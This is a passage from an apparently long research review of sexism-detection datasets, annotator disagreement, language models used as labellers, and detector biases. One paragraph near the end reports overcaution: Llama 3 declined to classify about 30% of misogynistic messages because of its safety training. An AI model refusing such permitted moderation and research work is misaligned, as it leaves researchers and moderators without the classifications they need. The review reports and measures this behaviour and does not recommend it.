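The organisers score entries in two main ways. Hard scoring uses the label that at least four of the six annotators chose. It drops the most disputed tweets, the 1,229 (12% of the total) that split three–three, and treats a four–two vote the same as a unanimous one. Soft scoring compares a system's probability with the share of annotators who said "yes", so the ideal answer for a tweet with four "yes" votes is 0.67.

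The official measure for soft scoring extends a formula called the Information Contrast Measure:

ICM = 2·IC(s) + 2·IC(g) − 3·IC(s ∪ g)

Here s is the system's output, g is the human labelling, and IC is information content, which is higher for rarer labels. The score is IC(g) if s and g are identical, and −IC(g) if the system outputs nothing. The organisers rescaled the results so that a perfect match with the annotators scores 1 and answering "yes" to everything scores 0.

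| Output for the 2023 test tweets | Rescaled soft score |
|---|---|
| Exact share of annotators who said "yes" | 1 |
| Correct majority label for every tweet | 0.69 |
| Best system that gave probabilities | 0.64 |
| Best system that gave yes-or-no answers | 0.57 |
| Always "no" | 0.12 |

Replacing six answers with their majority lowers the score from 1 to 0.69. Predicting probabilities helped, but even the best system did worse than someone who knew only the majority answers.

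Part of the spread is due to chance, which no system can predict. If exactly half of all readers would call a tweet sexist, six randomly chosen readers would still split five to one or agree unanimously 22% of the time. Röttger and colleagues think getting a representative picture of opinion on one text takes dozens or even hundreds of annotators. They cite a study of toxic language that had 641 annotators but could cover only 15 texts.

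Later editions of EXIST moved away from text. Plaza, Carrillo-de-Albornoz and colleagues (2025), in *Overview of EXIST 2025*, reused the 2023 tweets and added TikTok videos, which eight trained students labelled in pairs of one man and one woman. With two labels per video, the share of "yes" answers can only be 0, 0.5 or 1, which is much coarser than with six labels. The 2026 competition covered only memes and videos. Of the 1,306 entries listed on the EXIST website, 523 gave probabilities and the rest gave single labels.

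The 2026 organisers also recorded viewers' eye movements, heart rate and brain activity. *Human-Centered Multimodal Fusion for Sexism Detection in Memes* (2026) justifies such recordings on the grounds that agreement on whether a meme is sexist is low (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.28) and that the recordings might provide a more objective signal. The signal may show that something affected a viewer, but a sexist joke and a news report about an assault could both have that effect.

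### Whether gender, age or background changes the labels

EXIST's design lets researchers compare groups of annotators on the same tweets. Magnossão de Paula, Culpepper and colleagues (2025) did this for 7,958 tweets in *The Effects of Demographic Instructions on LLM Personas*.

| Annotators | Labels | Share "sexist" |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 23,874 | 45.9% |
| Men | 23,874 | 45.2% |
| Aged 18–22 | 15,916 | 43.6% |
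| Aged 23–45 | 15,916 | 46.6% |
| Aged 46 or over | 15,916 | 46.5% |

The difference between women and men was not statistically significant. The youngest group labelled significantly fewer tweets as sexist, but only by about three percentage points.

Two groups can label the same number of tweets as sexist and still disagree about which ones. Krippendorff's alpha between the women's labels and the men's was 0.48. This alone doesn't establish a gender gap, because two groups of women might agree no better with each other. Testing for a gap would require the alpha between randomly chosen groups, which Magnossão de Paula and colleagues don't report.

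*Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (Mohammadi, Shahedi and colleagues, 2025) fitted a statistical model to the EXIST labels to separate the influence of the tweet, the individual annotator and the annotator's background. The model left out 69 of the 725 annotators because they belonged to rare groups. Its results are odds ratios, where 1 means no difference from the comparison group. Neither gender (1.06 for women) nor age made a significant difference. Annotators with only a high-school education were less likely to call a tweet sexist than those with a bachelor's degree (0.63), and Latino annotators were less likely to do so than white annotators (0.46).

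The two most extreme ratios are hard to interpret. Black annotators had a ratio of 5.50, and people living in Africa had a ratio of 0.06. Multiplied together, these give a Black annotator in Africa a combined ratio of about 0.3. If most of the Black annotators lived in Africa, the model had little data for separating the effect of race from that of location. The ratio of 5.50 is also not marked as significant in the paper's table, so it is weak evidence that Black annotators see more sexism.

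According to the abstract, demographic factors account for 8% of the variance in the labels, a figure repeated in the 2026 paper. The published numbers don't support it. The variance is 33.72 for tweets, 5.54 for individual annotators and 0.30 for language. A model of this kind also has a fixed residual variance of π²/3, or about 3.29, which represents random noise and brings the total to 42.85.

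| Source | Share of the variance |
|---|---|
| Tweet | 79% |
| Individual annotator | 13% |
| Language | 1% |
| Random noise | 8% |

The 8% is therefore almost certainly all noise, with no demographic effects. The 13% for individual annotators is more interesting because it measures differences that remain after controlling for gender, age, ethnicity, education and region.

In the 2026 study by Mohammadi and colleagues, the most lenient of the 348 annotators of English tweets called 10.5% of their tweets sexist, and the strictest called 93.0% sexist. Each group of six annotators labelled a different set of about 57 tweets, so some of this range comes from the tweets. The researchers sorted the annotators by labelling behaviour into three clusters, which called an average of 22%, 44% and 64% of their tweets sexist. Cluster membership had no significant association with gender, age, ethnicity,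 education or country. Cramér's V, which runs from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association), was at most 0.13, and below 0.07 for gender and age.

Balancing a team by gender and age therefore does not balance strict and lenient annotators. Only 30% of the English tweets had annotators from all three clusters, and 14% had annotators from just one. A dataset builder could get a better mix by giving all candidates the same trial texts and choosing both strict and lenient people.

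There is less evidence on expertise and attitudes. In the EDOS trial, trained annotators applied the guidelines far better than crowdworkers, but the comparison probably favoured the trained annotators. None of these studies of EXIST labels measured what the annotators thought about women and men. The 2026 edition gave its viewers a 24-item questionnaire, but it covered thinking styles, such as open or intuitive thought. Giving annotators the psychological scales that Samory and colleagues used to define sexism would test more directly whether people with sexist attitudes overlook sexist text.

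### Language models as annotators

A language model can label text far more cheaply than people can. Six labels for each of EXIST's 10,034 tweets make 60,204 judgments, which would cost about $3,600 at the six cents per judgment that Samory and colleagues paid. If the instructions and a tweet take 400 tokens, and a model costs one dollar per million tokens, the same number of judgments would cost about $24.

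In 2025, Mohammadi and colleagues compared four models' labels with the majority label on 326 English and 366 Spanish tweets from EXIST. The models received a plain instruction and no training on the task.

| Model | Accuracy, English | Accuracy, Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| GPT-4o | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.50 | 0.43 |

A BERT model trained on 90% of the labelled tweets reached 0.77 and 0.79 on the rest. GPT-4o mini did about as well without any of those labels. This is good evidence that a model can replace a lot of human labelling on familiar kinds of text. All four models date from 2024, and current ones may well do better.

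Training on human labels made a later model agree more often with the human majority. In their 2026 study, Mohammadi and colleagues trained three copies of GPT-4.1 mini, each on the labels of one cluster of annotators, and let the copies vote. Their best version matched the human majority on 90.3% of 342 English test tweets, compared with 72.5% for copies without this training. The training tweets had about 15,500 human judgments, so the method extends human labelling but still depends on it.

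Some of the improvement probably came from learning EXIST's unusual question. The question in the prompt was only whether a tweet "contains sexism", while the human annotators also had to answer "yes" for tweets that described or criticised sexism. This would help explain why the untrained copies labelled only 14% or 15% of the test tweets "yes", while the human majority labelled 39% "yes".

### One viewpoint, many times over

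The untrained copies gave the same answer on 97% of the tweets, as expected from one model with one prompt. Asking a model three times is therefore a poor substitute for asking three people. If three people are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently, their majority is right about 90% of the time. If three copies are also each right 80% of the time but make the same mistakes, their majority is still right only 80% of the time.

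Telling each copy to answer as a different kind of person has worked badly as a remedy. When Mohammadi and colleagues described one cluster of annotators to each copy, all three still agreed on 79% of the tweets, and the F1 of their vote rose only from 0.65 to 0.68.

Magnossão de Paula and colleagues assigned genders and ages to five models. Without such instructions, every model agreed slightly more with women than with men, by 0.03 to 0.04 in Krippendorff's alpha. Telling GPT-4 that it was a man raised its agreement with men from 0.325 to 0.336. Telling it that it was a woman raised its agreement with women from 0.365 to 0.401 and its agreement with men to 0.360, which was higher than when it was told it was a man. With GPT-3.5, both instructions lowered agreement with both groups.

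Two smaller models gave similar results. Tavarez-Rodríguez, Sánchez-Vega and López-Monroy (2025), in *Demographic Biases and Gaps in the Perception of Sexism*, queried each model six times per tweet and correlated its share of "yes" answers with the human share. With no assigned identity, the correlation was 0.59 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.61 for Gemini 1.5 Flash 8B. Assigning genders lowered Llama's to 0.41 and raised Gemini's only to 0.62. With no assigned identity, both models also matched women's labels slightly better than men's. This may be because the women's labels were more consistent with one another, which would make them easier for any competent annotator to match, rather than because the models share a female viewpoint.

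Training on different people's labels produces more variety, but it can exaggerate the differences between those people. In one version, Mohammadi and colleagues trained the copies further using only the tweets on which the clusters disagreed. The copy for the lenient cluster then labelled 1.5% of tweets "yes", although its human annotators averaged 21.5%. The copy for the strict cluster labelled 95.3% "yes", against a human average of 63.5%. The majority vote was still right on 86.6% of the tweets, because these two copies mostly cancelled each other out and left the decision to the third. A good majority score can therefore hide exaggerated versions of the views a dataset is supposed to preserve. Adding tweets on which the clusters agreed brought the two rates back to 22.8% and 55.0%.

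Cheap model labels are therefore much more promising for prescriptive annotation than for perspectivism. A builder who wants one guideline applied consistently can accept a single viewpoint as long as it matches the guideline's, but recording how readers differ still requires asking different readers.

Even for prescriptive work, nearly all this evidence concerns sexist tweets, already the best-covered kind of text. The closest evidence on subtler bias comes from *The Confidence Trap* (Sabir, Kängsepp and Sharma, 2026), which measured whether six small models assigned a higher probability to "him" or "her" at the end of sentences about occupations. The models' preferences matched the human judgment of which version was more biased in 61% to 73% of cases, compared with about 50% for guessing. This measures the models' word predictions, which is different from asking a model to apply a written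 definition.

A direct test of whether a model can label generic pronouns as people do would be inexpensive. The definition is short, and Hitti and colleagues' grammatical filters can supply candidates. If people labelled 400 of them and a model matched 90% of those labels, the margin of error would be about three percentage points. The builder would also need to read the 40 or so mismatches. Scattered errors would do little harm, but if the model regularly mistook "his" in a story about one particular man for generic "he", it would repeat the error throughout the dataset, and a detector trained on the dataset would learn it.

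## What trained detectors learn from these datasets

A detector that has learned a dataset's mistakes and peculiarities can still score well on that dataset, because builders usually take the training and test texts from the same collection. In a cross-dataset test, researchers train the detector on one collection and test it on another that somebody else gathered and labelled. *Towards generalisable hate speech detection* (2021), a review, calls this a more realistic way to estimate how a detector will do on new text, and traces such studies back to 2018.

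### From one collection of tweets to another

In *How Does Counterfactually Augmented Data Impact Models for Social Computing Constructs?*, Sen, Samory and colleagues (2021) trained two detectors on the texts that Samory and colleagues had relabelled, most of them tweets. One was a logistic regression, which weighs individual words, and the other was BERT. The researchers tested both on held-out texts from the same collection and on 3,436 English tweets from EXIST. The table gives macro F1, averaged over five runs.

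| Detector | Training texts | Same collection | EXIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Original | 0.79 | 0.50 |
| BERT | Original | 0.84 | 0.56 |
| Logistic regression | Original and edited | 0.72 | 0.55 |
| BERT | Original and edited | 0.81 | 0.66 |

Without the edited texts, logistic regression classified EXIST tweets no better than a coin toss, which would give a macro F1 of about 0.50, and BERT did only slightly better. BERT's F1 on the sexist class alone fell from 0.82 to 0.42.

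Adding more posts of the same kind may not help much. In *Sexism Detection on a Data Diet*, Bandyopadhyay, Assenmacher and colleagues (2024) trained BERT on 23,541 texts from EDOS and the data of Samory and colleagues. Removing up to half of these texts at random did not significantly reduce the model's performance, either on held-out texts from the same sources or on EXIST and the Reddit data of Guest and colleagues.

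Removing the examples that seemed easiest did much more damage. One of their measures of easiness, pointwise V-information, compares the probability that a model gives the correct label *y* after reading the text *x* with the probability it gives without reading anything:

PVI = log₂ P(y | x) − log₂ P(y)

After the researchers removed the 20% of texts with the highest values, almost no sexist ones were left, probably because of the formula. About 20% of the training texts are sexist, so a confident correct answer on one of them scores up to log₂(1/0.2), or 2.3 bits, while a harmless text can score at most log₂(1/0.8), or 0.3 bits. Nearly every sexist text that the model recognises therefore scores higher than every harmless one and counts as "easier". Ranking the two classes separately would avoid this problem when trimming a dataset.

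### Definitions, sources and shortcuts

A detector can fail on a new dataset because the dataset's builders defined sexism differently, because the text comes from a different source, or because the detector had relied on a shortcut. The usual cross-dataset test doesn't separate these causes, but some comparisons come close to isolating one.

The two collections in the table define sexism differently. EXIST counts tweets that report or criticise sexism as positive, while Samory and colleagues asked whether the message itself was sexist. If a quarter of EXIST's positive tweets were reports or criticism, a detector that applied the narrower definition perfectly would have a recall of 0.75 and a precision of 1, for an F1 of 0.86 on the sexist class. For F1 to fall to 0.42 in this way, nearly three-quarters of the positive tweets would have to be reports or criticism. That seems unlikely, so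 the difference in definition probably explains only part of BERT's drop.

The platform can't explain much of it either, because both collections come mainly from Twitter. But the source of a text also affects its topics and style. Samory and colleagues tested this with their 764 questionnaire statements about women and men, which crowdworkers had labelled under the same definition as the tweets. Detectors trained on some of the statements and tested on others reached an F1 of at most 0.72. The best detector trained on a broader mixture reached 0.63, even though the mixture included some questionnaire statements. The unfamiliar style seems to lower F1 by about 0.09, although the statements are evidently hard to classify even for detectors trained on similar ones.

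The minimally edited tweets are the best test for shortcuts because they keep the source, the topic and most of the words. Samory and colleagues replaced all the non-sexist tweets in a test set with sexist tweets that had been edited to be non-sexist. A word-based detector's score fell from about 0.90 on the original test set to below 0.70 on the new one. The detector had evidently learned the usual topics of sexist tweets, which the edited tweets shared.

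A crude program confirms that the original data made this possible. It labelled as sexist any tweet containing a word from a list of gendered terms, such as "mother" or "waitress". On the combined data of Jha and Mamidi, with the original labels, it had a macro F1 of 0.73, so a detector's score of 0.80 on this data overstates what it has learned. Perspective, the automatic toxicity rater, did worse than the word list on all the tweet collections, because it reacts to aggressive phrasing and many of the sexist tweets are polite.

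### What edited tweets teach, and what they cost

Edited tweets can also serve as training data. Samory and colleagues made them a quarter of the training set, keeping its size the same. Their detectors then did as well or better on edited test tweets and no worse on the original ones. They also detected 1 to 10 percentage points more of the sexist originals, depending on the dataset. In the 2021 experiments by Sen and colleagues, training on edited tweets lowered BERT's score by three points on the collection it was trained on but raised it by ten on EXIST. The gain on unfamiliar tweets matters more to anyone who wants to use the detector on new text.

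Detectors also learn from the edits to treat gender words as signs of sexism, which nobody intended. In 79% of the edits, the editor changed a gender word, as when "Females should not commentate on sport" became "AI should not commentate on sport". The word for women is the only difference between these two versions, and it does make the first one sexist, but most sentences about women are not sexist.

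Sen, Samory and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactually Augmented Data and Unintended Bias*, measured the drawback by testing BERT on the 2,224 EXIST tweets that contain gender words and on the items about women in HateCheck, a set of short, difficult sentences for testing hate speech detectors.

| Test texts | Edits in training? | Sexist texts flagged | Harmless texts flagged | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
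| EXIST, with gender words | No | 36% | 16% | 0.57 |
| EXIST, with gender words | Yes | 67% | 37% | 0.65 |
| HateCheck, about women | No | 43% | 32% | 0.49 |
| HateCheck, about women | Yes | 59% | 49% | 0.53 |

When trained with the edits, BERT found many more sexist tweets in EXIST, but its false-positive rate more than doubled. It flagged 53% of all these tweets, up from 27% without the edits. A detector scores each text and flags those above a cut-off, so lowering the cut-off of the detector trained without the edits might have achieved much of the same gain.

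The HateCheck results are worse than the rise in F1 suggests. Training with the edits made BERT flag more of both the sexist and the harmless items, but it became no better at telling them apart. When BERT was trained without the edits, the share of sexist items it flagged was 11 percentage points higher than the share of harmless ones. With the edits, the difference was 10 points.

More varied edits should reduce this problem because some leave the gender words in place, such as deleting "not" from "women are usually not as smart as men". Sen and colleagues recommend mixing edits that change gender words with edits that change something else, although their evidence that this reduces false alarms is clearer for hate speech than for sexism.

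In *People Make Better Edits*, the sexism detectors that did best on other datasets had also trained on a mixture, here edits by people and by three programs. The programs' edits were often poor on their own. One program changed "I do not like female engineering teachers" to "I do not like female managers teachers", and the new sentence entered the training data as non-sexist because the researchers assumed that every edit had removed the sexism.

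### False alarms on "woman"

Detectors reacted to gender words long before anyone trained them on edits. *Reducing Gender Bias in Abusive Language Detection* (Park, Shin and Fung, 2018) reports that a detector trained on an existing dataset labelled "You are a good woman" as sexist. The ordinary test set can't expose this fault if "woman" also occurs mostly in sexist tweets in that set, because treating the word as a sign of sexism then usually gives the right label.

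Park and colleagues therefore built their own test sentences from templates, such as "You are a (adjective) (identity term)". They filled the first gap with offensive words such as "stupid" or harmless ones such as "nice", and the second with pairs such as "woman" and "man". This gave 576 pairs, or 1,152 sentences. The sentences in each pair differed only in the gender word, so an abuse detector should treat them alike.

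They measured two things. AUC (the area under the curve) is the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen abusive sentence a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5. The false positive equality difference compares the false-positive rate (FPR) for each gender with the overall rate:

FPED = |FPR − FPR(women)| + |FPR − FPR(men)|

Suppose a detector flags 40% of the harmless sentences about women and 15% of those about men. The test has equal numbers of each, so the overall rate is 27.5%. Each group's rate differs from that by 12.5 points, and the two differences add up to 25 points. In this test, FPED is therefore the gap between the rates for women and men.

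Park and colleagues trained several neural networks on about 18,000 tweets, a third of them sexist, from the line of work that Waseem and Hovy had begun. They then tried three remedies:

- **Gender swapping** adds a copy of the training tweets in which male and female words have changed places, so that neither gender occurs more often with the sexist label.
- **Debiased embeddings** replace the network's initial word representations with ones from which other researchers had removed gender stereotypes.
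- **Training on general abuse first** exposes the network to 60,000 tweets labelled for abuse of any kind before it learns from the sexism data.

The table shows the results for one network, a GRU, which reads a text word by word.

| Remedy | AUC, real tweets | AUC, templates | FPED |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.887 | 0.633 | 0.254 |
| Gender swapping | 0.879 | 0.657 | 0.040 |
| Swapping and debiased embeddings | 0.873 | 0.667 | 0.027 |
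| General abuse first | 0.874 | 0.761 | 0.181 |
| All three | 0.854 | 0.854 | 0.059 |

Gender swapping almost closed the gap between women and men and only slightly reduced performance on real tweets. But the AUC on the templates hardly rose, so the network was now classifying phrases like "a good woman" and "a good man" equally badly. Training on extra data about general abuse improved accuracy more than swapping did but narrowed the gap less. Combining the two methods did fairly well on both measures.

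The low AUC on templates may partly reflect a difference in definitions. "You are a stupid man" counts as a positive example in this test because it is abusive, but it is reasonable for a sexism detector not to flag it. The same network trained only on general abuse had a template AUC of 0.997 and an FPED of 0.037. Park and colleagues suggest that the general dataset was less biased because it was larger, better balanced and more systematically collected. They may be right, but the dataset was also labelled for abuse, which is what the templates test.

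Whether swapping produces correct labels also depends on the definition of sexism. Swapping turns "Women can't drive" into "Men can't drive" and keeps the label "sexist". The label is correct if the dataset covers prejudice against men, but wrong in EDOS, which covers only abuse directed at women.

Nozza, Volpetti and Fersini (2019), in *Unintended Bias in Misogyny Detection*, used the template method to test whether the error rates of a detector trained on the English AMI tweets changed from one synonym for "woman" to another. They took the synonyms from a thesaurus, added plurals, and dropped those that appeared fewer than three times in the data. Putting the remaining terms into templates such as "appreciate (identity term)" and "hit (identity term)" gave 1,464 sentences, half of them misogynous.

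To correct this, they added tweets from Waseem and Hovy's dataset for the words with the most lopsided distributions, until each word's share of misogynous tweets matched that of the whole training set. They also did this separately for tweets of different lengths. As a control, they added the same number of random tweets. Each difference in the table is the sum of the gaps between the individual words' error rates and the overall rate, so lower is better. These sums cover many words and can't be compared with those of Park and colleagues.

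| Training data | False-positive difference | False-negative difference | AUC, real tweets | AUC, templates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMI tweets only | 17.49 | 20.64 | 0.717 | 0.634 |
| With random tweets | 12.18 | 26.90 | 0.714 | 0.638 |
| With balanced tweets | 8.80 | 12.42 | 0.700 | 0.644 |

Balancing cut the false-positive difference by about half, but adding random tweets achieved about 60% of that reduction, so much of the benefit came from having more tweets of another kind. Balancing had a clearer advantage in false negatives, where adding random tweets made the differences between words larger. Like swapping, balancing made the detector's errors more even but left it hardly any better at classifying the templates.

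One template, "(identity term) should be protected", is labelled non-misogynous. But Jha and Mamidi collected examples of benevolent sexism because the idea that women need men's protection can belittle them, and in EDOS, one example of a backhanded compliment is a remark that women are delicate and need cherishing. A detector that flags "Women should be protected" may therefore have correctly learned a broader definition. Templates remove the ambiguity of real posts, but their labels still depend on how the dataset's builder defines bias.

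### Misogyny without slurs

Detectors also miss remarks that express contempt for women without any slur. The ten best systems in the EDOS competition all missed the same 100 or so sexist posts in the test set. Kirk and colleagues give the share of these posts in each category, which makes it possible to work out how often the systems missed each category.

| Category | Sexist posts in the test set | Missed by all ten systems | Share missed |
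|---|---|---|---|
| Prejudiced discussion | 94 | about 16 | 17% |
| Animosity | 333 | about 41 | 12% |
| Threats | 89 | about 9 | 10% |
| Derogation | 454 | about 34 | 7% |

Kirk and colleagues thought the pattern fitted the idea that animosity is often implicit while threats are usually explicit. The claim about animosity is better supported than the claim about threats. Threats make up the fewest misses mainly because the test set contains few of them, and the systems missed them at a higher rate than open derogation. For example, the systems missed an explicit post asking how to learn to choke a woman, perhaps because it was phrased as a question. They had the highest miss rate on prejudiced discussion, which includes arguments that discrimination doesn't exist or is justified.

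Muti, Ruggeri and colleagues (2024), in *Language is Scary when Over-Analyzed*, tested language models on SBIC+, the English collection of messages that imply misogyny. They asked each model for only a verdict in one test, and in another asked it to state the hidden assumption first. The assumption behind "good girls don't get raped", for example, is that a victim is to blame. *RAGing Against Misogyny* tested a newer model on nearly the same messages in 2026.

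| Detector | Recall on SBIC+ |
|---|---|
| BERT, fine-tuned on other hate speech data | 0.342 |
| Mistral 7B, no examples in the prompt | 0.319 |
| Mistral 7B, with examples | 0.416 |
| Llama 3 8B, no examples | 0.609 |
| Llama 3 8B, with examples | 0.719 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, no examples (2026) | 0.966 |

SBIC+ can't show whether the rise from 0.609 to 0.966 reflects better detection. Every message in it is misogynistic, so it can only measure recall, and a program that flags every text would score 1. Llama 3.1 may be much better at recognising implied contempt, or it may just label text misogynistic more readily. Finding out would require harmless messages with similar words and tone, such as jokes about wives that don't belittle them.

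The comparison with BERT is also weaker evidence against fine-tuning than it seems. That model was trained on a different hate speech dataset, so its score of 0.342 is another cross-dataset result. A BERT model trained on implied misogyny might do much better.

Refusals also affect the scores. Llama 3 often declined to answer because of its safety training, and Muti and colleagues counted each refusal as "not misogynistic". When they gave the model examples and asked it to state each message's hidden assumption, its recall was 0.616. Counting refusals as correct would have raised this to 0.913, so the model must have declined about 30% of the misogynistic messages. A moderator could reasonably send refused messages to a person, but neither score measures how well that would work.

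Even a correct classification doesn't show that a model understood the message. Muti and colleagues read the assumptions that Mistral gave for 150 English messages and found that its reason was wrong for 37% of those it had classified correctly. Asking models for reasons could also turn a correct classification into a wrong one. In a sample of such cases, the models tended to treat a remark about women as one about people in general, which made it seem harmless.

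Some of the errors are debatable. In one message, the writer jokes that their ex was hit by a bus, but that they lost their job as a bus driver. The model's output was that the text contained no assumption about women or gender, which Muti and colleagues counted as a wrong inference. But nothing in the joke identifies the ex as a woman. The label depends on the reader assuming this, which a gender-bias detector should be wary of doing.

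### Do detectors still need labelled data?

There is some evidence that labelled training data may be unnecessary if a language model can classify posts from a written instruction. In the 2025 comparison by Mohammadi and colleagues, GPT-4o mini did about as well on EXIST tweets as a BERT model trained on their labels. In *People Make Better Edits*, ChatGPT (then GPT-3.5), given only a few examples in its prompt, often beat a RoBERTa model (a relative of BERT) trained on thousands of texts. The comparison was fair in one respect, since neither model had trained on the test collections.

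The exception was EDOS, where ChatGPT did worse than the trained models. EDOS was the newest of the test sets, and the researchers suspected that ChatGPT had been trained on the older ones, which would mean its good scores on them partly reflected memorization. This is plausible but unproven, because EDOS also differs from the older sets in its definition of sexism and its share of sexist posts. The same doubt applies to any later model's scores on EDOS, because its labels have been public since the 2023 competition.

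Training on labels has still helped large models. The team that won the EDOS category task used a version of Google's PaLM and tuned its prompt on the labelled posts. In later experiments by Mohammadi and colleagues, training on EXIST's labels made GPT-4.1 mini agree with the human majority much more often.

A longer prompt that explained EXIST's unusual definition might have achieved some of that gain. A fair test would therefore give the untrained model the annotators' full guidelines. If it matched the trained one, a few pages of instructions would have replaced thousands of labels. This seems increasingly likely for kinds of sexism that a guideline can describe, because current models are considerably stronger than those in these comparisons, most of which date from 2024 or earlier and several of which are small.

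Labelled test data are still needed to tell whether the instructions worked. Small changes to a prompt can have large effects. In *RAGing Against Misogyny*, Llama 3.1 had a recall of 0.966 on SBIC+ with a plain prompt. Recall fell to 0.806 when the researchers added definitions from a slang dictionary, and to 0.723 when they added passages from feminist books. But people who compared the model's explanations preferred those written with the books more often than those written without them. Someone who judged the prompts by reading a few explanations could therefore have chosen the one that missed the most misogyny.

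A test set can be much smaller than a training set. With 400 biased and 400 unbiased sentences, a builder could estimate a recall of 0.80 to within about four percentage points and a false-positive rate of 5% to within about two. The sentences must be new to the model, so it is better to use text that nobody has yet published with labels. The unbiased sentences must include some that resemble the biased ones, or the measured false-positive rate will be too low.

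All the tests above concern sexism or misogyny, and none gives a separate score for generic pronouns or for exclusionary terms such as "policemen". Good results on EDOS don't show that a detector can find either type, because none of the 11 EDOS classes covers them. A detector that applies the EDOS labels correctly should usually not flag "A programmer must carry his laptop", but an editor who wants neutral wording would count that as a miss.
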